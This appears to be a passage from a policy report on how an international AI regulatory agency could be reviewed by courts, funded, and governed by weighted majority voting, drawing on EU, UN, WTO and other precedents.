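Cases under other EU digital laws suggest what to expect. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Digital Services Act, 120 million euros, over the social network X. According to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*, X, its owner Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each challenged the decision in the General Court in February 2026. In one of these cases, summarised in the Official Journal of the European Union's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), the company asks the judges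 to annul the whole decision, or failing that the part addressed to it, or failing that the fines.

Apple has contested its status as a "gatekeeper", a company so large that the Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on it. That status is much like the classification of a model as posing systemic risk. One issue in the July judgment (General Court, 2026) was whether every disputed act could be challenged in court. A company can usually sue only over an act that changes its legal position, so the same issue could easily arise over the AI Office's dialogues with companies and its requests for information.

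If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents of summer 2026, the General Court will probably have to decide whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. That could take years. The Commission fined Intel 1.06 billion euros in 2009 for abusing its dominance in computer chips, and the litigation over that fine ended only in 2024, when Intel won. A lawsuit does not by itself suspend the Commission's decision, but a judge can suspend it in urgent cases.

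A provider can also dispute a systemic-risk classification without suing, by asking the Commission itself to reconsider. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can submit evidence against the classification when it notifies the Commission of the model. If the Commission has designated the model by its own decision, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

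Companies have much less protection against international organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025), only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). National courts usually treat international organisations as immune. A company with a grievance against an AI agency would normally have to persuade its own government to take up its case.

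The International Seabed Authority is again an exception. A mining company with a contract can sue the Authority before a special chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal in Hamburg. Except in emergencies, the Authority must give the company a reasonable opportunity to use its legal remedies before carrying out a sanction. The chamber cannot strike down the Authority's rules or substitute its own judgment where the Authority has discretion. China, Russia, Britain and France are all parties to the convention that set up this system.

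### A common reading of the law

A national judge who is unsure what an EU law means can ask the Court of Justice under Article 267, and a court whose rulings cannot be appealed generally must ask. The Court of Justice interprets the law, the national judge decides the case, and courts in all 27 states then follow the interpretation.

The first questions to the EU's Court of Justice about the AI Act came from a dispute over an unpaid phone bill. A Bulgarian telecoms company sued a customer, who argued that its automatic billing fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk AI. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) reports that a Sofia court referred 17 questions in November 2024. In a second Bulgarian case, listed on EU Law Radar, a website that follows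 EU litigation, one question is whether a human expert's check of an automated result satisfies the right to an explanation.

Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, doubts that either case can succeed under the Act yet, because of timing and other problems. The Court can also decline to answer, as it did when it rejected another request from the Sofia court, involving the same telecoms company, for lack of information (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026). Still, the procedure could soon matter for general-purpose models. If a German company sued a model's provider in a German court and the case depended on when a provider "places a model on the market", the Court's answer would also apply in Ireland and France.

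An international treaty has no such procedure by default. American and Chinese judges could read the same duty differently, and neither would have to refer the question to an international court. The nearest equivalent is an advisory opinion from the ICJ, which UN bodies and authorised agencies can request. These opinions are not binding, but states can agree in advance to treat them as binding. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities does this for disputes between the UN and a member, and an AI treaty could do the same. However, the process would be slow, and only the agency could request an opinion.

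### Governments before the Court

When a member state breaks EU law, the Commission first sends it a letter of formal notice and usually gives it two months to reply. In September 2026 the Commission sent such letters to 18 countries over new electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). If the Commission is not satisfied with the reply, it issues a formal opinion with a deadline and can then go to the Court under Article 258.

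A member state's failure to designate its AI regulators is an obvious subject for such a case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, in June 2026, ten months after the deadline, nine member states had designated both the authorities the Act requires, 12 had done so only in part, and six had designated none.

The Court cannot impose a payment for this in its first judgment. Article 260 allows that only when a state has failed to report how it has put a directive into national law, and the AI Act is a regulation. The Commission would have to win once, wait for the state to ignore the judgment, and then win again. In 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus another million for each further day it did not comply, for ignoring an earlier ruling on its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from the EU funds it was due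 to receive.

An AI agency that relied on national regulators would need this power far more often than the Commission does for general-purpose models. If a government told its regulator to do nothing, the agency would have to get the government to change course.

### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ can order a state to keep its promises, but only if the state has consented to its jurisdiction. A state can consent to a single case or accept a treaty that sends disputes to the court. It can also sign the "optional clause" in the court's statute, which accepts jurisdiction in advance over disputes with any other state that has done the same. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the number to 75 of the UN's 193 members (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*).

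Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 75 states that accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The United Nations' *Declarations recognizing as compulsory the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* does not list Russia, and notes that the People's Republic of China refused in 1972 to recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance. France withdrew in 1974, while Australia and New Zealand were suing it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States withdrew in 1985, after the court had agreed to hear Nicaragua's case about American support for armed rebels.

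Several supporters of an AI institution are also missing from the list, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye, whose leaders signed the September appeal, once accepted the clause but no longer do.

Even a state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction may be able to avoid a case. Canada requires six months' notice before another state sues it and can change its terms at any time with immediate effect, so it could exclude the dispute during the notice period. In *Compulsory in Name Only*, Penny (2026) regards Canada's amended terms as an effective withdrawal. Britain's declaration has the same two conditions (International Court of Justice, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2017). It also excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognised nuclear states consent to the court's jurisdiction and take part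 in the case. Britain could also exclude disputes about frontier AI by writing to the UN Secretary-General.

A clause in the AI treaty giving the International Court of Justice (ICJ) jurisdiction over disputes would be more promising. Most ICJ cases involving the United States have come from such clauses, according to the Congressional Research Service. But states can also withdraw from the agreements that contain them. Mexico relied on one of these clauses when it sued the United States over José Medellín and other prisoners on death row. The United States lost, and withdrew from the agreement the following year.

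If the losing state ignores a judgment, the winning state can go to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself. The United States used its veto this way after the court ruled for Nicaragua in 1986. Security Council Report (2016), a research organisation, found that the Council has rarely acted on ignored judgments.

### The South China Sea award

China could not stop the Philippines from taking it to arbitration. Both belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires members to accept binding settlement of many disputes, and the Philippines brought a case in 2013. China refused to take part and argued that the arbitrators had no power to decide the dispute because it was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries.

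The five arbitrators heard the case without China and, in July 2016, rejected its claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea. China declared the ruling void, and its coastguard has continued to block Philippine vessels. The tribunal had compulsory jurisdiction, as the EU's Court does, but it had no payments to withhold and no national officials who would carry out its ruling against their own government.

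### The WTO's missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) came closest to a worldwide court for disputes between states. From 1995, a member sued by another member could not refuse the case. A panel ruled first, and either side could appeal to the seven-member Appellate Body. A ruling took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to retaliate with trade restrictions.

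WTO members appoint appeal judges by consensus, so a single member can block an appointment, and the United States began to do so. In December 2019 two judges finished their terms, leaving only one, too few to hear a case. Since then a state that loses before a panel has been able to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, so the ruling never takes effect. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that Colombia asked on 24 November 2026, on behalf of 132 members, to fill the vacancies. It was the 102nd attempt, and the United States again refused. The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples.

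At the same meeting the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties. WTO rules allow it to delay a panel this way only once, but if the United States lost, it could still appeal to the empty body.

Some members have built a replacement by agreeing, since April 2020, to send appeals to arbitrators. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) puts the number of participants at 61, and the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists China, the EU, Britain and Japan among them. Arbitrators have already ruled against a great power. In July 2025 they overturned a panel's decision in China's favour and ruled for the EU, which had complained that Chinese courts were stopping patent holders from pursuing cases abroad.

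The United States and India have not joined the arrangement, which covers a dispute only if both sides belong. India fears that a working replacement will reduce the pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), a former chair of the Appellate Body, expect it to remain inactive for years.

### Does a strong regulator need a court?

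This history suggests an argument against giving an international AI agency anything like the Commission's powers:

1. States and companies accept a powerful regulator only if a court can overrule it.
2. Rival powers will not accept such a court.
3. An agency that includes rival powers therefore cannot have such a regulator.

There is good reason to believe the first premise. A government that gives officials power over its companies wants some protection against their mistakes. It may also want an outside interpreter to hold the other members to the deal. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses a definition of "hard" law that includes giving a third party the power to interpret and enforce it, and notes that hard law makes promises more credible because breaking them has more serious consequences.

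Yet states have accepted intrusive inspections without a court above them. The OPCW can send inspectors to any member to look for chemical weapons, as Wasil and colleagues describe, and the nuclear agency's board of governors can refer a state to the Security Council. Under the START treaties, American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces, and a commission of officials from both countries handled disputes by consensus. This worked under the first treaty, but it did not help after Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year.

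In each of these cases, inspectors establish the facts and governments decide what to do about them, so states had less to fear from an inspector's mistake. The seabed convention lets its Authority penalise companies, but also gives them access to a court. So the first premise looks roughly right for penalties and wrong for inspections. Inspections may be harder for AI than for chemicals, because a careless inspection could leak a model's weights and no later court ruling could undo the leak. Before inspectors arrived, a laboratory would want a ruling on what they may copy.

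The second premise is too broad, because rivals have accepted a compulsory system. The United States and China were both subject to the WTO's from 2001, when China joined, until 2019, and they sued each other repeatedly. The system lasted only as long as the United States was willing to appoint judges, which is a warning to anyone who wants to repeat it.

The argument also uses "such a court" in two senses. The first premise calls for judges who can overrule the agency, but the evidence for the second, including the Nicaragua and South China Sea cases, is about judges who ruled against states. A great power has much less to fear from a tribunal in which the agency is always the defendant, and might want one to protect its companies. Four of the five permanent members have accepted the seabed chamber on roughly those terms.

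The United States could still object that judges reviewing the agency would have to interpret the treaty, and that their interpretations would gradually create new obligations for states, as it says happened at the WTO. A treaty could reduce this risk by making each ruling binding only in its own case and, as with the seabed chamber, by barring judges from reviewing the agency's general rules. But members would then lose much of the uniform interpretation that the EU gets from its Court of Justice.

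The argument does not rule out giving inspectors wide discretion, or even fining companies, if a tribunal can review these decisions. It is a much stronger objection to a court that could make the United States or China carry out the agency's decisions.

### What could stand in for the Court

| Substitute | Reviews decisions for companies | Rules against states | Gives one reading of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
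| Internal review panel | Yes, if it can cancel decisions | No | Only for the agency's own staff |
| Arbitration agreed in advance | Yes, if the agency and the company have both agreed to it | Yes, among states that have joined | Partly, since different arbitrators can disagree |
| National courts | Yes, for measures their own regulators take | Only against their own government | No |

The Security Council set up a form of internal review after the EU's highest court ruled against an EU measure enforcing its sanctions. In 2001 the Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. He had no way to contest the evidence. In 2008 the Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure as it applied to him. The next year the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from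 the list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the Security Council's sanctions committee unanimously disagrees within 60 days or a member refers the case to the full Security Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012.

The five permanent members thus agreed to outside review of decisions about terrorism, but only for that list, and the Council can still make the final decision. An AI agency could set up a similar panel that includes engineers and must decide within days or weeks, which would suit AI better than fifteen years of litigation. Companies would have to trust that the agency did not control the panel through appointments or money.

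Of the three, only arbitration could handle a dispute between governments. It could also cover companies if they signed contracts with the agency, as seabed miners do with their regulator. Courts in most countries, including the United States, apply the same arbitration treaty. But the United States and China apply it only to commercial disputes, and a company could argue that a dispute over a fine for unsafe AI is not commercial.

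Review in national courts would require the least change from governments, because many already have it. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that two US senators introduced a bill in September 2026 to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If such a board enforced an international agency's standards, companies could presumably challenge its penalties in federal court. Other governments would find it harder to trust Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, to rule against a regulator that was lenient with a favoured company.

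None of these would make a reluctant great power enforce the rules at home, but arbitration could at least settle what the other members may do in response. Under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, for example, a member that thought the board had been too lenient with the United States could ask arbitrators to cancel the American certificate. The other members could then impose the trade bans without American cooperation, much as the winner of a WTO case could retaliate, though they would still have to be willing to bear the cost of the bans.

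## A common budget

The Commission could collect Hungary's fine by deducting it from money Hungary was due from the EU budget. Most international organisations cannot do this. They bill each government and depend on it to pay, so a large payer can bargain over what the organisation does. The EU budget protects the AI Office from most of this bargaining, because governments cannot choose which parts of the budget they pay for.

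### The EU's own resources

Article 311 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) requires the EU's budget to be "financed wholly from own resources", apart from other revenue such as fines. Own resources are money the EU is legally entitled to, although national authorities collect it or pay it over. Despite the name, national treasuries contribute most of this money. According to *The Union's Revenue* (European Parliament, 2025), 60 to 70% comes from charging each country the same percentage of its gross national income. Customs duties bring in another 10 to 15%, after member states keep a quarter to cover collection costs. The rest comes from a share of value added tax and a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging.

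Governments gave up much less control over this money than over the AI Act. The Council must agree unanimously on the kinds of revenue the EU may have and on their upper limit, currently 1.4% of the EU's gross national income. Every member state must then approve the decision under its own constitution. The Council must also agree unanimously, with Parliament's consent, on the financial framework, which sets spending ceilings for seven years. It can decide by qualified majority only on the annual budget within those ceilings, which it adopts together with Parliament. The Commission proposed new sources of revenue in 2021 and 2023 but failed to get the Council's approval. It tried again in July 2025 with a package that includes a charge on large companies.

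The vetoes matter now because the EU is negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034. National leaders ended a summit on 27 November 2026 without a deal, although António Costa, who chairs their meetings, had cut the Commission's plan by about a tenth, to 1.78 trillion euros. Germany had made its support conditional on all 27 countries helping to finance a loan to Ukraine (Zhu, Zhang and Zhang, *Special EU summit lays bare divisions over long-term budget, Ukraine funding*, 2026). Leaders will resume talks on 17 and 18 December (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget*, 2026). If they still have no deal when the current budget ends in 2027, the treaty extends that year's spending ceilings, so the Commission would not run out of money.

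### What the AI Office costs

The Commission funds the AI Office from its own budget. In 2025 it put the Office's staff at more than 125, but many of them promote research and the use of AI. Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. In 2025 the Commission also advertised contracts worth about 9 million euros for outside specialists to help test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. For comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than 100 million dollars.

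Critics mostly call these sums too small, as Pour Demain did when it recommended at least 160 staff for supervising models. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts, who broadly agreed that the durability of AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on their scope or technical details. The study also stresses the resources of the authorities. The survey took place before the Commission could enforce anything against model providers, and very few respondents came from industry, so it is better evidence that resources for enforcement matter than for any particular number of staff. The Commission also has to recruit engineers whom AI companies would pay far more.

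The next budget could make this harder. Zhu and colleagues report that Costa's compromise would give the part of the budget for competitiveness, prosperity and security about 16% less than the Commission asked for. That part would include the successor to the Digital Europe Programme, a main source of money for the Office's outside work.

A member state cannot use its contribution to stop a particular case. If the Commission investigated Mistral, the French government could not deduct its share of the cost from its contribution. France owes that money to the EU budget as a whole. It must pay interest if it is late, and the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice if it refuses to pay. In 2022 the Court found that Britain had failed to collect enough customs duty on Chinese clothes and shoes while it was a member. Britain paid more than two billion euros, including interest, although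 it had already left the EU.

France could ask the other governments and Parliament to cut the AI Office's funds in the annual budget, but it would need a majority. It could also threaten to veto the next seven-year budget framework, but a veto would hold up farm subsidies and regional funds across the EU, including France's own, for the sake of one company. Fines go into the general budget, so they do not give the AI Office a reason to be harsh.

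### Assessed contributions

An assessed contribution is the share of an organisation's budget that a member state is obliged to pay. According to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, the UN starts with national income, averaged over periods of three and six years, and makes reductions for debt and for low income per person. No state pays less than 0.001% or more than 22% of the budget.

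For 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% of the United Nations' regular budget, the maximum share. China pays 20.004%, up 4.75 points, and Japan is third at 6.930%, according to The Japan Times (2024). Among the other permanent members of the Security Council, Britain pays 3.991%, France 3.858% and Russia 2.094%, according to United Nations figures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) use versions of the same scale. The IAEA's regular budget is somewhat more than 400 million euros a year, and the OPCW's is roughly 80 million.

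Members have a legal duty to pay, but each national government still has to find and send the money. The US Congress capped the American share of UN peacekeeping at 25% in 1994. The UN now charges 26.15%, so the debt grows even when the US pays all that Congress allows, as Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) explains. A president can also hold back money that Congress has approved. In 2025 the White House moved to cancel $520.5 million meant for international organisations, according to the Better World Campaign, an American group that lobbies for UN funding.

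The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026). Unpaid dues to the regular budget reached a record 1.57 billion dollars at the end of that year. In May 2026 the UN's head of management, Catherine Pollard, warned that the UN's cash would last only until mid-August, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). The United States paid 725 million dollars in September, but at the end of that month it still owed 1.31 billion to the regular budget and 2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1. Washington has disputed the UN's figures.

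One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. The UN had to credit unspent money to its members, even when it was unspent because members had never paid it. The credits reduced the next year's income, and the cycle repeated. The General Assembly changed the rule in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). By then the UN had already cut its 2026 budget to $3.45 billion, $270 million less than the previous one, and removed almost 19% of staff posts, IISD reports.

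Governments can also refuse to fund particular UN work, which EU members cannot do with the EU budget. KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* describes 153.4 million dollars in American "policy-based withholdings", including 10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, which the United States accuses of bias against Israel. Like the United States, China had not paid its 2026 dues in full by 18 August, though 129 other members had. Late payment can cause trouble even when a government does not refuse to pay, because an organisation without cash has to stop hiring and travelling while it waits.

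The main penalty for not paying UN dues is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state whose debt reaches two years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, with exceptions for states that cannot pay. The penalty does not affect votes in the Security Council, so a permanent member keeps its veto.

### An agency with 100 million dollars

Suppose an international AI agency has a budget of 100 million dollars and sets its members' contributions by the UN scale. The United States then owes 22 million and China 20 million. The agency spends 70 million on salaries, buildings and security, which it cannot cut quickly, and 30 million on inspections and tests.

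| Who pays | Income | Left for inspections and tests | Rise in the others' dues needed to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members | $100 million | $30 million | None |
| All except the United States | $78 million | $8 million | 28% |
| All except the United States and China | $58 million | Nothing, and salaries and other fixed costs are $12 million short | 72% |

If the United States stopped paying, the agency would lose 22% of its income but about 73% of its inspections and tests. China's leverage would grow, because its 20 million would then be more than a quarter of the agency's income. If China threatened to stop paying too, the agency would have to choose between satisfying China and dismissing staff. If China left first, the United States would gain leverage in the same way.

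A smaller, targeted refusal would do less harm. If an inspection of an American laboratory cost $5 million, the United States could withhold its 22% share, or $1.1 million, and the agency could cover the shortfall from elsewhere in its budget. A great power that wanted to stop the inspection would have to threaten its whole contribution.

Even the whole contribution is small, though. The twenty countries whose leaders signed the September appeal could replace both the American and the Chinese dues for about 2.1 million dollars each on average. The American share of the UN's regular budget alone is about 760 million dollars. An agency that stays small is therefore fairly safe from financial pressure if its other members prepare to replace lost dues. One that needs a billion dollars a year for its own computing centres would be much more exposed. Money from Germany or Canada would still not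 get inspectors into a laboratory in California or Beijing.

### Fees from AI companies

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in Geneva, earns about 95% of its income from fees. Most of these come from companies and inventors applying through it for patents in many countries at once. A government that is angry with the organisation cannot easily cut off this money, because its own companies want the service. But the income still comes largely from a few countries, since applicants in China, the United States and Japan file well over half of the international patent applications.

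Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms pay the Commission an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profits to cover the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no equivalent. A fee based on profits would suit AI badly, because several leading developers have run at a loss and could pay nothing while needing the most supervision. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and in September 2025 the General Court ruled for them because the Commission had set out its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fees stand while the Commission corrected this.

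An AI agency would have far fewer payers than the patent system. If five companies covered its budget equally, each would supply 20%, the same share that China pays of the UN's regular budget. A company could threaten to withhold its next model from testing, which would deprive the agency of both the fee and the information. Charging for each test would be worse, because the agency would want to keep its customers. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' products and could take their business elsewhere.

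States could reduce the danger by fixing the fee several years ahead, basing it on revenue or computing power, and requiring companies to pay it regardless of what inspectors find. Collecting the fee would require national laws. If the US Treasury collected it from American companies and passed it on, the agency would again depend on Washington for payment.

Governments can also be required to pay for their own inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes states with chemical weapons pay for inspections to verify their destruction, so the United States and Russia bore much of that cost. A similar rule for AI would reduce what poorer members pay, but it would make the agency depend even more on the two countries it most needs to inspect.

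### Donated money, staff and computing power

Voluntary contributions can replace missing dues quickly. In January 2025 Michael Bloomberg's foundation, Bloomberg Philanthropies, offered to cover the American share of the UN climate secretariat's budget. But donors can stop giving at any time, and many attach conditions. The World Health Organization gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, much of it for purposes the donors choose. An AI agency funded this way might be unable to pay for inspections of its donors' laboratories, even if it had plenty of money for studying deepfakes.

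Governments could also lend staff and keep paying their salaries. This would help an agency that cannot match the pay of AI companies, and countries with their own AI testing institutes have experts to send. But lent experts may remain loyal to the government that pays them. The UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments, and lost much of its credibility after reports that American intelligence had used it to spy. When the Security Council replaced the commission in 1999, it required the new inspectors to be UN employees, and paid for them out of Iraq's oil revenue.

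Computing power would probably be the most tempting gift. Testers need a lot of it to run long tasks with AI agents, and cloud companies could donate it at little cost. But cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon also develop their own models and have invested in other developers. They could withdraw the gift just before a test that might embarrass them, and the agency would have to keep its methods secret from them while running tests on their machines. Public supercomputers would avoid these problems, but the agency would then depend on the governments that own them.

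### An endowment or a reserve

An endowment would give the agency the most freedom from annual bargaining. If the agency spent 4% of the fund each year, it would need an endowment of 2.5 billion dollars to provide 100 million a year. States seldom give that much in advance to a body they can no longer punish by withholding money. The Crop Trust, an international organisation that supports seed collections, has been building an endowment since 2004 and is still well short of its target. A few rich founders, or AI companies looking for goodwill, could supply the money faster, but they would expect a say in the agency's rules and its first appointments.

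A reserve for emergencies would be much cheaper. About 126 million dollars would replace the dues of both the United States and China for three years, long enough to negotiate with them or change the scale of dues. The agency would depend on whoever could freeze or release the money, so the treaty would need to let the agency's head draw on the reserve automatically when a payment is late, without a vote that includes the late payer.

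The UN's reserve was far too small for this. Its Working Capital Fund held 250 million dollars in 2025, enough for less than a month of the regular budget, and members paid into it in the same proportions as their ordinary dues. United Nations (2025) reported that the UN had borrowed all of it by October. An AI agency would have to fill its reserve at the start, while the United States and China were still paying, because once they stopped, the other members would already have to cover the missing dues.

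## Decisions by qualified majority

If every decision of an international agency requires unanimity, any member government can block the agency by voting no, even while paying its dues in full. EU governments gave up this veto for most legislation, including the AI Act, and agreed to let a large enough majority of the others outvote them.

### The EU's rule

The Council passes a law by qualified majority if at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so a law opposed by only three passes even if the other 24 have less than 65% of the population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against. When the Council acts without a proposal from the Commission, it needs 72% of states (20 of 27) with the same share of the population.

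Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% of the EU's population, which would be enough to block any law if the rules did not require at least four states to do so. In November 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act, the three governments jointly opposed binding rules for the large models on which companies build AI products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. They needed one more state to block the law, and neither side could be sure whether they would find one. The two sides bargained, and in February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed the text.

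### Votes under the AI Act

Amending the AI Act requires a proposal from the Commission, a qualified majority in the Council and a majority in Parliament. Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council followed on 29 June (Council of the EU, *Voting result*, 2026).

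The Commission can use delegated acts to change some parts of the Act, such as the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. It must first consult experts from every member state, but they do not vote. Under Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*, Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The Council needs the higher majority of 20 states to object, because it is not acting on a Commission proposal. Political scientists would call this a reverse majority, because a step goes ahead unless a stated majority votes to stop it. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

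Implementing acts fill in the practical details of the law, such as how the Commission conducts an evaluation. Article 98 sends many of these drafts to a committee of member states (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 98 Committee Procedure*). The committee follows the procedure in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011). A Commission official chairs it but does not vote. The Commission must adopt a draft that a qualified majority supports and must not adopt one that a qualified majority opposes.

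Often neither side has a qualified majority. The Commission may then usually adopt the draft, unless at least 14 of the 27 states oppose it or it concerns certain sensitive subjects, including the protection of human health or safety. In those cases the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote again. If the appeal committee also lacks a qualified majority, the Commission may generally adopt the draft.

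| Decision | If no side has the majority it needs | Votes in the Council or committee that stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the AI Act | The amendment fails | 13 states, or four with more than 35% of the population |
| Delegated act | It takes effect | 20 states with 65% of the population |
| Implementing act | The Commission may usually adopt it, if necessary after an appeal | 15 states with 65% of the population |
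| Case against one company | The Commission decides | None, because governments do not vote |

The committees seldom reject the Commission's drafts. An older Commission report, summarised by the European Parliament, found that well over 90% of committee opinions in all fields were positive, most of them unanimous or by consensus, and that hardly any were negative. When governments disagree, the Commission usually adopts its draft anyway. In 2018 the appeal committee considered 12 drafts on health and consumer policy and reached no opinion on any of them. The Commission adopted 11, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

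In July 2026 the AI Act's committee approved *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which gave the Commission considerable power. Evaluators may ask for a model's weights and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious harm. Governments could have blocked these rules in the committee, whereas in the AI Board they could only have objected, because the Board is advisory.

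### Votes by population

Suppose the United States, China and India joined an international AI agency with the twenty countries whose leaders signed the September appeal, and the agency copied the EU's rule. The agency would have 23 members, so a decision would need the support of 13. By the UN's estimates for 2025, India has 1,464 million people, China 1,416 million and the United States 347 million. The twenty signatories listed by the President of the Republic of Finland have about 496 million together.

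China and India would together have 77% of the members' combined population. With any 11 signatories, they could pass a standard for AI laboratories against the votes of the United States, which has most of the laboratories. To block it on population, the United States would need either China or India, plus two more states. The support of all twenty signatories would not be enough, because they and the United States have less than a quarter of the population. Without China or India, they would need 11 votes against the standard, which would leave its supporters one vote short of the required 13.

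China could block with any three other members, even Iceland, Estonia and Bahrain. India could do the same.

### Votes by computing power

An agency could instead weight votes by AI computing power, on the theory that countries with the most to regulate should have the most say. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, and China about 15%. That leaves at most 10% for India and the twenty signatories. The data cover only part of the world's clusters, and the figure for China is especially uncertain.

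The result does not depend on exact figures, though. As long as the American share is at least 65%, the United States meets the weight requirement alone and needs only 12 other states to pass a decision, even if China and India both oppose it. China would not have enough computing power to block a decision, even with the support of India and every signatory. It would instead need ten other states to vote with it.

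| | By population | By AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9% | About 75% |
| China | 38% | About 15% |
| India | 39% | At most 10%, shared with the signatories |
| Twenty signatories | 13% | At most 10%, shared with India |
| Partners the United States needs to block | China or India, plus two others | Any three states |
| Partners China needs to block | Any three states | Any ten states |

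With the EU's four-state requirement, a standard would pass under either weighting if the twenty signatories voted for it and the United States, China and India all voted against it, because three states are too few to block. The requirement protects smaller EU countries from three large neighbours, but in this agency it would let countries with 13% of the population, and hardly any frontier laboratories, overrule those three.

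The great powers would presumably insist on removing the EU's rule that a blocking minority must include at least four members. Without that rule, China and India would each have a veto if votes were weighted by population, but the United States would not. Only the United States would have one if votes were weighted by computing capacity. The agency could require 65% by both measures, but then all three would have a veto, and the treaty could just as well grant those vetoes directly.

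### The search for neutral weights

Neither measure is neutral, because everyone can work out in advance who gains from it. Computing power is also hard to assign to a country. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates that belongs to an American company could count for either. The agency would have to verify each country's computing power before its first vote, and governments would have a reason to exaggerate theirs. A country could also gain votes by building more of the computing power the agency was supposed to control.

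EU members have had the same dispute on a smaller scale. Until November 2014, each state had a negotiated number of votes in the Council. Weights based on population then replaced these. Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* calculated that the change cut the 22 smallest states' share of voting power from 52% to 30%. europa.ba, an EU website for readers in Bosnia and Herzegovina, presented the same change as a gain for smaller nations. It also mentions that Poland had the change postponed until 2014, five years after the treaty containing it took effect.

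States have nevertheless agreed to weighted votes in organisations that members fund. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough note that relies partly on language models, describes several. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, bases votes mainly on the size of each member's economy. Changes to its treaty or to members' shares need 85% of the votes, and only the United States has enough votes to block them alone. ITER, a project to build an experimental fusion reactor, includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and weights votes by contribution. The EU has 45% of the votes and the next largest members have about 10% each. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, its choice of director-general and many other matters, so rival states there have accepted weighted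 voting mostly on matters where being outvoted would not hurt them much.

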